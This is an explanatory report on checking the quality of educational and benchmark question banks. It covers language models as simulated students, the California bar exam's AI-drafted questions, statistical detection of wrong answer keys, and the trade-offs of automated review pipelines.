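"Even" means only that the test found no clear difference between a bank's problems, and with 5 to 20 answers per problem it could easily have missed one. The bank about blocks on slopes had 48 problems and 242 students, or about five answers per problem. Its success rates varied more than those of any other bank in the exams, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, yet it counted as even. That verdict is reasonable because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 21 points with so few answers, but it doesn't show that the problems are equally hard.

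The researchers also tried to find uneven banks without using students' answers. They had 17 open language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answer every problem in 20 banks once. They used the share of models that got a problem right as that problem's success rate. By this measure, 14 of the 20 banks were even.

The two percentages look like close agreement, but only 13 banks were in both sets:

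| | Uneven for the models | Even for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven for students | 2 | 1 |
| Even for students | 2 | 8 |

The models and the students agreed on whether a bank was even in 10 of the 13 cases, the same number as if the models had called every bank even. The models did little better at ranking the problems within a bank. The correlation between their success rates and the students' ranged from −0.37 to 0.54 and was negative in five banks.

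Some of the disagreement arose because the models couldn't see pictures. In a bank on projectiles where the figure was essential, students averaged 81% and the models 27%. Practice may also have evened out differences in difficulty between problems for the students. The smallest models failed almost every problem and the largest solved almost every one, so their results couldn't show which problems were harder.

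The models' mistakes were more useful for explaining why a problem was hard. In one problem, a 250 kg boat moving at 3 m/s drifts 5 m against a drag of 150 N, then stretches a net by 2 m before it stops. The net's spring constant is 37.5 N/m if drag is counted over the full 7 m. A model that Liu and colleagues examined ignored the drag over the last 2 m and got 187.5 N/m. Students also found this problem one of the hardest.

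In another problem, a stunt performer falls 15 m onto a mat, but the text doesn't specify whether the 15 m ends at the ground or at the top of the mat. The models did badly on it, while the students' results looked normal. The students had asked about the height during the exam, and the whole class got a clarification. A careful reader could have found this fault, but it didn't show in the students' scores.

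### How much the text alone predicts

In *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, Schmucker and Moore (2025) asked how well automatic checks for badly written questions predict how students will perform on them. They used 7,126 multiple-choice questions in science, technology, engineering and maths from a platform with 448,000 students. According to Moore and Diana, the flaws flagged by the checks explained 21.6% of the variation in difficulty overall, and 3.0% in maths.

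Even explaining 21.6% of the variation makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing that every question is of average difficulty. In maths the improvement is about 1.5%. The flags worked better as a rough filter for easy questions. In one example, about 80% of the questions they picked out were easy, though they missed more than half of the easy ones.

Questions whose longest option was correct tended to be easier, while negatively worded ones tended to be harder. Moore, in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, suggests that these opposite effects cancel out when researchers count all flaws together. He grouped the flaws and found that students took 14% longer over confusingly worded questions on a medical licensing exam, 19% longer on a database course and 29% longer in maths. Only students can supply response times, though these comparisons can't prove that the wording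 caused the delay.

Flaw flags are also a crude summary of a question. Other text-based methods predicted difficulty with moderate to strong accuracy in some settings, according to a review cited by Liu and colleagues. Discrimination is harder to predict because it depends on how success differs between stronger and weaker students, as *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out.

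### Can language models stand in for students?

If a language model could answer like a class of thirteen-year-olds, a publisher could calibrate questions overnight. This is difficult because the model has to make the same mistakes those students would make.

The best recent results come from telling the model what each imaginary student knows. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), researchers had models play students at four levels of attainment, from "below basic" to "advanced", and fitted an item response model to the answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* that the resulting difficulty estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with those from real American maths tests.

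Zhou and colleagues described each imaginary student skill by skill. They used 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 real middle-school students had answered. The questions involve five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. A student either has or lacks each skill, which makes 32 possible profiles. The software turns a profile into plain sentences, and the model answers the test as that student would.

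The table gives the results for the most successful of the eight model set-ups, Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on:

| What the model knew about the students | Rank correlation with real difficulty | Typical error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| A skill profile, chosen at random | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| A skill profile, in realistic proportions | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The realistic proportions in the last row came from the 536 students' own answers, which simulation is supposed to replace. The middle row doesn't depend on those answers, and its 0.86 is still a strong result. But fraction subtraction splits unusually neatly into skills, and the data set is decades old and freely available, so the models may have seen the questions in training.

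The simulated students' answers were also more reliable for ranking questions by difficulty than for estimating how difficult each one was. An error of 0.90 in estimated difficulty could make a question that an average student has a 50% chance of answering correctly look like one with a 29% chance. The researchers used a one-parameter formula, which assumes that every question separates strong students from weak ones equally well, so the simulation couldn't show which questions do this best.

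Säuberli and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They gave 18 open models 1,053 questions in reading, history and economics, and compared each model's confidence in the right answer with the share of real students who chose it. The best correlations, on reading questions for learners of English, were between 0.32 and 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, some models were more confident on harder questions. These are best-case figures, because the researchers had adjusted the models' confidence to fit the students' answers. They conclude that models shouldn't replace students in a field test without further preparation.

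One reason is that models are too capable. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which strong models scored as well as the top 5% of real students, and one model got 99% right whichever student it was told to imitate. On a Brazilian national exam, ten models underestimated how hard the questions were. Models also resemble each other too closely to reproduce the spread in a real class. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes models that didn't reliably do better when told to act as pupils in higher grades.

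The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Säuberli and colleagues only asked models to choose the right answer, while the successful studies described partial knowledge in detail. A publisher could reasonably use simulated students to decide which questions to field test first. A stricter trial would use unpublished questions and record the simulated difficulties before any student answered.

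### The California bar exam of February 2025

About 4,200 people took California's exam for new lawyers in February 2025, which used a new set of multiple-choice questions. The State Bar had hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write most of them and took others from its own exam for first-year law students. In October 2024, staff realised that some topics had too few questions. They asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's testing consultants, to provide more, and ACS used ChatGPT to draft them. According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, 29 of the 200 questions on the exam came from ChatGPT drafts, including 23 of the 171 that counted towards scores.

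The state's Supreme Court hadn't known about this and demanded an explanation in April 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions*, 2025). Fortune quoted a critic who called non-lawyers' use of AI to draft the questions "just unbelievable".

ACS edited the draft questions for structure but not for legal accuracy. Panels of lawyers and law teachers then read every question without knowing its source. The State Bar told the court that at least one subject expert had also reviewed each question for accuracy.

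The California State Auditor found a weaker process, in which one expert covered all seven subjects and 23 questions did not go through his main review. Those 23 came from a trial exam in November 2024, and the State Bar left them unedited to serve as benchmarks for the rest. Twelve days before the real exam, the expert looked at all 200 questions and found 60 that needed small corrections and six that might be legally wrong, but it was too late to change them. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that the State Bar's executive director learned of some typing errors from Reddit.

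The November trial had covered only 49 questions. The best 35 went into the exam, including 11 of ChatGPT's, but the exam's other 165 questions had no field test. The State Bar therefore had to judge those questions by the answers of examinees whose careers depended on the result.

The first two rows of the table come from the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026). A question had a performance problem if it was too easy or too hard, separated strong from weak candidates poorly, or had options that hardly anyone chose. The other rows come from the State Bar's figures, and the last is calculated from its averages and its lists of individual questions.

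| | ChatGPT drafts | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| With negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Average discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | about 0.18 | about 0.18 |

The State Bar gave the court averages for the scored questions only, after removing every question with negative discrimination. On those averages, the ChatGPT questions look almost as good as the others. The gap is wider when the removed questions are included.

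As a group, the ChatGPT questions performed worse. With only 29 questions, the true rate of problems could be anywhere from about 28% to 62%, but even the low end is well above Kaplan's 16%. The statistics can't show that ChatGPT was the cause. ACS wrote its questions late, on topics nobody else had covered, and almost half were on criminal law and procedure. A team of attorneys wrote and edited Kaplan's questions. People working under ACS's conditions might have done just as badly.

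The figures also can't show whether candidates did badly because a question was flawed or because the exam was disrupted. The testing software crashed so often that the State Bar adjusted the scoring, which raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%. Only 3% of candidates answered one constitutional law question correctly, and almost nobody answered it at all. The State Bar suspected that the software had failed to deliver the question properly.

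The statistics were least useful for checking whether a question got the law right. Of the six questions with suspected legal errors, four came from Kaplan, two from the first-year exam and none from ChatGPT. On one of the six, a criminal law question, 90% of candidates chose the recorded answer, and its discrimination was 0.20, twice the State Bar's minimum target. Two of the six had been among the best-performing questions in the November trial.

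## What if the question bank is wrong, leaked or too narrow?

A question with a wrong answer key can still have good statistics and enter a bank if most students share the mistake. This may have happened with the criminal law question on the California bar exam. If a publisher later compared new questions with that one, the error would spread. A bank is also weaker evidence if language models or students have already seen its questions, and it helps little with subjects or kinds of question that it hardly covers.

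### How a wrong key shows up in the answers

Suppose a bank holds the question about the car that travels 150 km in 2 hours, but with B, 300 km/h, as the key. The publisher ranks students by their scores on the rest of the test and compares the 50 strongest with the 50 weakest:

| Option | Strongest 50 | Weakest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 75 km/h | 44 | 18 |
| B: 300 km/h (recorded key) | 2 | 17 |
| C: 148 km/h | 3 | 9 |
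| D: 152 km/h | 1 | 6 |

A simple measure of discrimination is the success rate of the strongest students minus that of the weakest. This is 4% − 34%, or −30 points, with B as the key, but would be 88% − 36%, or +52 points, with A. The counts for each option also suggest what the key should be. If the strongest students had split between A and C, the question might have two correct answers.

A wrong key doesn't always produce this pattern. With ten students in each group instead of 50, the margin of error on the −30 would be about 32 points, so the result could be due to chance. If nobody chose B, discrimination would be zero, and only the 0% success rate would look odd. The ranking of students also depends on the other keys. One wrong key in 20 hardly affects it, but if most were wrong, the best students would get the lowest scores and the correct keys would look faulty.

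In real classes, the answer key is often right even when most students disagree with it. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, studied short polls that speakers gave to interns during online lectures. The poll records didn't include the correct answers, so the researchers worked them out from the lecture transcripts without looking at the votes. In 90 polls, most of the class disagreed with the researchers' answer. A second reading of the transcripts changed that answer in 28 polls (31%) and confirmed it in the other 62. The researchers didn't recheck the polls where most of the class agreed with their answer, so we don't know how many of those answers were wrong.

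### Language models as the test-takers

A majority vote counts a struggling student as much as a strong one. Methods that take ability into account do better, at least when the test-takers are language models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied such a method to seven benchmarks, which are question sets for testing AI systems. They gave 20,986 questions to 114 models and fitted two curves to each question's answers. On one curve, a model's chance of matching the answer key rises towards 100% as its ability increases, and on the other it falls towards zero. The method flags a question if the falling curve fits better.

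The method flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys, after the researchers set aside questions with no clear best answer. The share was 73.5% when they ranked questions by how many of the 114 models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% when they counted only the ten strongest models. Most of the improvement therefore came from focusing on the strongest models.

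No independent experts confirmed the flags. The verdicts on which keys were wrong came from GPT-5.4, which was given other models' arguments for and against each key. The researchers read the top of the list and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes rated a key correct when the question was a matter of opinion. By its verdicts, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. But there were about 18,300 unflagged questions, so the method missed roughly 550 such keys and caught about 710, a little over half of the total.

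The 95% may not hold for school tests either, because most of the flagged items are about which of several chatbot replies is better. The two sets closest to a school test contain 6,211 multiple-choice maths questions, and the method flagged only 26 of them. That may be because these sets have few wrong keys.

Language models can answer 20,000 questions without a field test. They are poor guides to how hard a question is for thirteen-year-olds, but this matters less when looking for wrong keys, because a wrong key is wrong whoever takes the test. Shared mistakes are a bigger concern. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were nearly identical, but some of the remaining pairs still had correlations of up to 0.78, so the 114 models provide fewer than 114 independent results. Smaller panels were less accurate. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share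 with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Strong models can also all choose the same plausible wrong answer while weaker ones guess, which produces the same pattern of results as an error in the answer key. Land and Bikel suspect that this happened on six graduate-level science questions whose keys they had assumed were right.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, give every option its own curve. In the basic version, the chance that a test-taker of ability *θ* picks option *k* is

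exp(*a*ₖ*θ* + *c*ₖ) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all the options

where *a*ₖ is how the option's appeal changes with ability and *c*ₖ is its general appeal. Take a question with only two options, equal in general appeal, where *a* is 1 for 75 km/h and −1 for 300 km/h. A strong test-taker (*θ* = 1) picks 75 with a chance of 88%, and a weak one (*θ* = −1) with a chance of 12%. If the recorded key is 300, its curve falls as ability rises while another option's curve climbs.

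Fei and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version to answers from 189 models on 31,554 questions. Knowing which option a model chose gave about twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether it answered correctly. They didn't test whether the curves find faulty questions.

A flag from any of these methods is a reason to look at the question. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists both wrong answer keys and questions that test the wrong skill, either of which can make answers fit poorly with the rest of a test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sends questions with unusual response patterns to experts, and *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses its flags to guide reviewers.

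### Two models against the key

A school without student data could use Gérard and colleagues' method, which flags a question when two language models give the same answer and that answer differs from the answer key. In the clinical pharmacology trial that Moore and Diana describe, the method flagged only 6 of the 17 defective questions.

The alarm probably misses so many wrong keys because both models have to find the right answer for it to go off. If one other option is right, each model finds it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the alarm goes off for 36% of wrong keys. If each model is right 95% of the time, it goes off for about 90%, so better models would help a lot.

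They would help much less with ambiguous questions, which Gérard and colleagues were also looking for. If a question has two defensible answers and one of them is the key, even an excellent model may choose the key. If two models independently pick between those answers at random, both choose the other answer only 25% of the time, or 50% if they always make the same choice. When a question is off-topic or gives away its answer, the key is usually right, so comparing the models' answers with it usually won't reveal the problem.

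Lombardi and colleagues instead treat a shared wrong answer as a shared misconception, so they count a question as ambiguous only if at least two models give different wrong answers. In the pharmacology test, though, 55% of the questions flagged because models agreed on an answer that differed from the key were defective, compared with 20% of all the questions, so such agreement seems to be useful evidence. Lombardi and colleagues' rule marked nearly two thirds of their 264 exam questions as ambiguous, so it would save a reviewer little time. They also had no expert verdicts on the full set to test the rule against.

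### When a model has already seen the questions

A model that saw a question and its key in training may repeat the key without working out the answer. This can make a checker look better than it is. Suppose a publisher tests a checker with 50 bank questions whose keys it has replaced with wrong answers, and the original versions of 25 are online. The checker has memorized the correct answers to most of those 25 and catches 24 of their wrong keys. It catches 15 of the other 25. The publisher measures a catch rate of 78%, but the rate on new questions is closer to 60%.

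A model may also have memorized mistakes. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (one that scores chatbot replies), agreed with 78% of the answer keys their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data included many public collections of rated replies, which may have contained some of these questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Either way, agreement with known mistakes is a useful warning sign, because a model that was accurate on the subject would usually reject them. If a model has memorized a mistake in a question bank, its agreement with the key would seem to confirm the mistake.

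*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked twelve multiple-choice benchmarks for online copies. Its software searches the web for each question with its answer, and a language model decides whether the results contain the same question or a nearly identical one. A page that only states the relevant fact doesn't count. The software found copies of 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Models tended to score higher on questions that were online.

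The true overlap may be larger. In a comparison with people's searches, 86% of the software's positive results were right, but judging by its scores, it found only a little over half of the questions that people found. One reason is that the search service for programs returned fewer results than the public search engine. Moore and Diana point out that finding a question online doesn't prove that a model trained on it, but a checker with web access could still look up the page and copy the answer.

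BenchMarker also looks for shortcuts by giving three models only a question's answer options and asking them to guess the answer and the original question. One question's options included styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it was the only drink, or it could work out that the question was probably about recycling. The toolkit counts only the first as a shortcut. It found shortcuts in 21% of one set's questions.

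BenchMarker checks questions for writing flaws using 19 rules similar to SAQUET's. It reported that every question in HellaSwag, a set with model-written options, broke at least two of them. The verdicts came from language models that were often wrong about individual rules, so the exact figure matters less than the general pattern, which was that sets written by crowdworkers or software had more problems than exams written by educators. Repairs had also caused problems. The benchmark MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by language models, which made the test harder but left some questions with implausible distractors or more than one correct answer.

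### Live tests and the cost of secrecy

Students can also leak questions by remembering or sharing them. A leaked question usually becomes easier, and if the answer key leaks, an error in it can become harder to detect. Suppose 20 of the strongest students in the first table had ranked so highly because they had a leaked answer list, and chose B because it was the answer on the list. The count for B among the strongest would rise from 2 to 22, and discrimination would go from −30 points to +10, so the wrong key would no longer stand out.

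Publishers limit this by retiring questions, but replacing them is expensive. Suppose 10,000 students a year each answer 25 scored questions and two new ones on trial. The publisher retires a question after 5,000 students have seen it, so it loses 50 questions a year. The trial questions bring in 20,000 answers a year, enough to test 40 new questions with 500 answers each. If a third of those fail, the publisher gains about 27 questions and the bank shrinks by 23 a year. A larger bank delays the first retirements but doesn't change the long-run rate, which depends on how many questions students see each year. To keep the bank from shrinking, the publisher would need to give each student more trial questions or let more students see a question before retiring it.

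Secrecy also makes wrong keys harder to find. Land and Bikel could audit public benchmarks because anyone can download them. They traced some errors to older collections whose keys later ones had copied without checking. Outsiders can't examine a secret bank this way, and neither can the teachers who rely on it. A publisher could commission an audit under a confidentiality agreement. But if the auditor sends live questions to an outside company's language model, the publisher needs to know whether that company will keep or train on them.

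### What the bank leaves out

Question banks often cover least well the subjects where teachers most need help. The large banks described earlier hold American maths and English questions or Chinese medical ones, so none would help much with a Welsh-language history worksheet. Translating bank questions into Welsh would keep the facts but might make the wording easier or harder, so the old statistics would no longer be reliable. Statistics also depend on who took the test. A fractions question that is hard for ten-year-olds may be easy for adults retraining as electricians.

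Tools developed for one kind of question can also do badly on another. Balepur and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an updated SAQUET on two collections that people had labelled for writing flaws. The table shows how well each agreed with the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement:

| Checker | Questions for testing AI systems | Exams written for students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
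| SAQUET | 0.28 | 0.48 |

SAQUET's developers had tuned it on the student exams, which partly explains its better result there. Different people labelled the two collections, which may also have affected the scores. Still, a school that relied on either column alone would choose the wrong tool for the other kind of question.

A checker can wrongly flag a question because its format is unusual. For example, a rule that allows only one correct answer will flag a question that asks students to select all the correct options. Moore and Diana also describe questions about a diagram in a video, which make sense while the video is on screen but look incomplete as text. They recommend recording each question's format first and letting the checker answer "not applicable" or "uncertain".

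A classifier trained on past decisions can make a narrow bank even narrower. Suppose 10% of the sound questions in a batch have an unfamiliar format, and the classifier wrongly rejects 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The unfamiliar format's share of the accepted questions falls to 5.3%. If the publisher then generates another batch in those proportions and filters it the same way, the share falls to 2.7%. Retraining the classifier on the accepted questions could speed this up. The publisher should measure the false rejection rate for each format separately, because the overall rate of 24% in the first batch hides the 60% rate for the unfamiliar format.

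### A weak bank in daily use

A long record of use does not guarantee that questions are good, as the polls in Sharma and colleagues' study show. The collection has 604 polls and more than 340,000 answers from 2,807 learners. The researchers could establish an answer key for 539 polls and calibrated those. In 121 of them (22%), discrimination was below 0.30, so the polls barely separated stronger students from weaker ones. For 65 of the 121, discrimination was below 0.30 even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The scores' reliability was about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too low for ranking individual students.

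Nearly all the polls were True/False. Among students who had answered at least ten, 77% chose "True" more often than "False", although "False" was the right answer in 54.6% of cases. Students got 76.9% of the true statements right and 64.0% of the false ones. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for each poll's purpose and number of respondents.

This matters if someone uses the polls as models for new questions. Turning a true statement into a false one might lower the success rate by about 13 points without changing what students need to know. The collection also has very few questions with more than two options, and most of its questions test recall or basic understanding, so a checker trained on it might treat a good four-option problem as unusual.

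The polls were ungraded and meant mainly to introduce and motivate interns, so weak discrimination did little harm. It would matter more if a publisher reused them in a graded test. Sharma and colleagues suggest that software could check discrimination and the balance of true and false answers before new questions reach students. Software can easily check the balance from the answer key alone, but it needs students' answers to measure discrimination.

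## How are the checks combined, and what is left for people to do?

A publisher with a large batch of new questions can run the cheap checks on all of them, and save experts and students for what software can't settle. In order of cost, the steps are:

1. Format rules look for missing or repeated options, a key that matches no option, and giveaways such as one option being much longer than the rest.
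2. Computation works out the answer wherever a question has one that a program can calculate.
3. Bank matching finds the closest tested questions, which can expose near-copies and doubtful keys.
4. Reference checking compares the facts in a question or explanation with a textbook or curriculum.
5. An expert reads everything that the first four steps flagged, plus a random sample of what they passed.
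6. A limited number of students answer the questions that will later count towards a mark.

Once someone has set them up, the first four steps cost little per question. Their order hardly affects the expert's workload, because the expert reviews every question that any of them flags. Format rules still go first, since a missing option or a garbled formula can disrupt every later check. Bank matching and reference checking usually involve a language model, and so does computation unless the question came from a template.

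Not every step suits every kind of material:

| Material | Automatic checks | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Maths question with a numerical answer | Format, computation, bank | Whether the wording matches the calculation |
| Factual multiple-choice question | Format, bank, reference | Whether a second option is defensible |
| Explanation or worksheet text | Reference, and computation for any sums | Analogies, level and order of ideas |
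| Essay question in history | Reference, for the facts it mentions | Nearly everything else |
| Chatbot's reply to a student | Computation, perhaps reference | A sample, after students have read it |

### When checks disagree or find nothing

Suppose a new question asks for the boiling point of water on a high mountain, and its key is 90°C. The question passes the format rules and the reference check, since water boils at a lower temperature at altitude according to the textbook. But bank matching wrongly flags it, because the closest question in the bank is about water at sea level and has 100°C as its key.

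A majority vote would get this right only by luck, because it would count a pass from the format rules in the answer key's favour even if the key were wrong. Those rules don't test the physics. It is safer to count each check only as evidence about what it examined. Here the bank and the textbook seem to conflict over the same fact, so an expert should see both the old question and the textbook passage, and could resolve the conflict in seconds.

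If none of the checks could examine a question's answer key, an expert needs to review the question, even if it passed every check for format and level. A school might accept the question without this review for ungraded practice, if it is labeled as having an unchecked answer.

### A batch of 1,000 questions

The following example uses invented rates. A generator writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions in maths and science, and 100 of them (10%) are faulty. Each check flags these shares of the questions that reach it:

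| Check | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | 20% | 2% |
| Computation | 25% | 1% |
| Bank matching | 10% | 3% |
| Reference checking | 50% | 8% |
| Trial with students | 40% | 5% |

An expert spends six minutes on each flagged question, recognises 90% of the real faults and clears every sound question. The publisher removes the faults that the expert confirms. Everything else goes on to the trial, and the expert then reviews whatever the trial flags.

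The format rules flag 20 of the 100 faulty questions, computation flags 20 of the remaining 80, bank matching 6 of the remaining 60, and reference checking 27 of the last 54. That makes 73 flagged and 27 missed. The expert overlooks about 7 of the 73, so 34 faulty questions go into the trial. The second column repeats the calculation for a better generator, with only 10 faulty questions in 1,000:

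| | 10% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions flagged by the automatic checks | 73 | 7 |
| Sound questions flagged by the automatic checks | 121 | 133 |
| Expert's time | 19 hours | 14 hours |
| Faulty questions left after this review | 34 | 3 |
| Faulty questions flagged by the trial | 14 | 1 |
| Sound questions flagged by the trial | 45 | 50 |
| Expert's time | 6 hours | 5 hours |
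| Faulty questions left at the end | 22 | 2 |
| Share of all flags that are false alarms | 66% | 95% |

With the weaker generator, the whole process takes 25 hours of expert time and leaves 22 faulty questions. An expert who read all 1,000 questions would need 100 hours and leave 10 faulty ones. The checks therefore save three quarters of the expert's time and leave about twice as many faults. This trade-off may be worthwhile for homework but not for an exam.

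For the trial, collecting just 50 answers to each of the 934 remaining questions would take almost 1,200 students answering 40 questions each, and 50 answers reveal only glaring problems. So a publisher would probably try out only the questions meant for graded tests.

Two assumptions make the example look better than real life. The first is that each check finds its full share of the errors the earlier ones missed, whereas real checks often miss the same errors. The second is that the checks can examine every question. If there were 150 questions they couldn't examine and all went to the expert, they would add 15 hours to the expert's work.

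### When the generator gets better

The checks work equally well in both columns, but the expert's results differ. With the weaker generator, the expert removes about 78 faulty questions, or one for every 19 minutes of work. With the better one, the expert removes about 8, or one for every two and a half hours, and 95% of the flags are false alarms.

If the false alarms made the expert careless, so that they recognised only 60% of the real faults instead of 90%, about 4 faults would remain in the better batch instead of 2.

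The publisher could respond by using a stricter cut-off for the reference check, so that it flags fewer questions. Suppose it then flags 30% of faulty questions instead of 50%, and 2% of sound ones instead of 8%. This saves the expert about six hours in the first review of either batch. It also lets 11 more faulty questions past the automatic checks if the generator is weak, but only one more if it is good. A cut-off chosen for one generator may therefore be wrong for a later one.

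It is also hard to confirm that the generator has improved. If an expert spends 30 hours reading 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1%. Adding known questions to the batch shows how well the checks work, but doesn't by itself give the generator's error rate.

Factual errors can be very rare in practice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. In some sessions on Eedi's maths platform, Google's LearnLM model drafted the tutor's messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the messages they had altered and found five factual errors. That count excludes any errors in the messages they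 had approved, so the true number could be higher.

A reference check that wrongly flagged 8% of sound messages would have raised about 290 false alarms to find, at most, those five errors. The tutors altered 926 messages, mostly to fix problems that no textbook or calculator could have flagged. Of these changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience, and another 19.5% changed the tone or persona.

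Students in the supervised AI sessions correctly answered 66.2% of first questions on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students with a human tutor alone. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero. No students used the model without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' changes mattered.

### Why a repair needs a second check

A publisher may prefer to repair a faulty question instead of deleting it, but a repair can change what the question tests. In the economics pilot by Firoozi and colleagues, described earlier, 17 of the 20 revised questions were flawless, but only 14 of the 20 kept their intended content. Between three and six of the flawless questions therefore did not test the intended content.

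For example, the question "Which of these would *not* shift the demand curve for coffee?", with "a change in the price of coffee" as the key, tests whether students know that a price change moves buyers along the curve without shifting it. A model told to remove the negative wording might ask which event *would* shift the curve, make "a rise in incomes" the key and replace the other options. The new question reads better and breaks no rule, but a student who misunderstands price changes could now get it right.

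In the batch with 100 faulty questions, the publisher removed 78 of them. If a model repaired all 78 and 30% lost their intended content, as in the pilot, about 23 would test the wrong thing, slightly more than the 22 faulty questions the whole process had missed. A repaired question should therefore go through every check again, and a person who knows what it was meant to test should compare it with the original.

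The person comparing the original and repaired versions should preferably not be the one who made the repair. Iembo and colleagues collected ratings of 36 health questions before and after revision. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference, while four of the study's own authors preferred the revised versions. Moore and Diana point out that the authors had also practised applying the criteria as a group, so bias may not be why the two groups differed.

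### Does expert checking help students?

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied what happened when a university course gave students AI-written material that a tutor had checked. First-year economics students at a British university took microeconomics and then macroeconomics, and sat one exam with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into a weekly podcast, a list of common questions and a study guide with a quiz.

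A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course materials and rewrote prompts or regenerated sections that were vague or didn't fit the course. Students received the result under the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The microeconomics half of the course had nothing similar that year, and neither half did the year before. Each year had 85 students.

| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
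|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (no AI material) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Macroeconomics (checked AI material in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

Dang and Nguyen estimate the benefit at 2.34 marks, which is the change in macroeconomics marks minus the change in microeconomics marks. This assumes that without the new material, macroeconomics marks would have fallen as much as microeconomics marks did. The rise of 0.73 marks in macroeconomics was not statistically significant on its own.

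About three quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students, and there was almost no difference from the 30th percentile upwards. The number of students with fewer than 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics and rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. Together, those changes amount to 24.7 percentage points. This result held when the researchers removed the eight students with the lowest macroeconomics marks from the earlier year, but the average gain fell to 1.41 marks and was no longer significant.

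Nearly half of the 24.7 points comes from worse results in microeconomics. If students spent less time revising microeconomics because macroeconomics had appealing new podcasts, results could fall in one and rise in the other without anyone learning more overall. Dang and Nguyen found no sign of this in the relationship between students' two marks, but they can't rule it out.

The study also can't separate the effect of the checking from the effect of the material itself, because no group received the same podcasts and quizzes unchecked. The benefit might have come from extra practice or from being able to replay an explanation. The researchers didn't record which students used which materials. They suggest giving some students a checked version and others an unchecked one, which would show whether the checking helped but would mean knowingly giving some students worse material.

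By the teaching assistant's own estimate, producing and checking each week's set took only about 30 minutes, or two and a half hours over the five weeks. It helped that the assistant knew the course and had few sources to compare the material with. Students seemed to value knowing who had checked the material. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the teaching assistant. That trust could mislead students if the label stayed while the checking became careless, so Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a record of who checked what and when.

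### A course that failed some of its own checks

Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026), in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, published such a record for a course that their organisation, Crew Scaler, had built. The course prepares professionals for a certificate in agentic AI (AI systems that carry out tasks) from the chip company NVIDIA. AI wrote the first drafts of the chapters, and a scripted set of checks then scored the material against numerical targets:

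| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the platform, on 20 examples | 95% |
| Invalid references between chapters | 0 of 268 |
| Chapters that reached the 70% target for teaching ideas in a sensible order | 5 of 10 |
| Progress towards the planned number of test questions | 63% |

The team later finished the bank of 530 test questions, but still had work to do on the order of ideas when the paper appeared. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the failures show the checks are measuring something. This is partly right, because a check that passes everything is useless. But a check can also fail the wrong chapters, and the paper doesn't compare the checks' results with an expert's judgment.

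Even the better scores are limited evidence of accuracy. A score of 19 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 76% to 99%. A valid reference between chapters shows that the link points to a real place, but the text there could still be false. The accuracy checks also adapt RAGAS, a toolkit whose measures normally depend on a language model.

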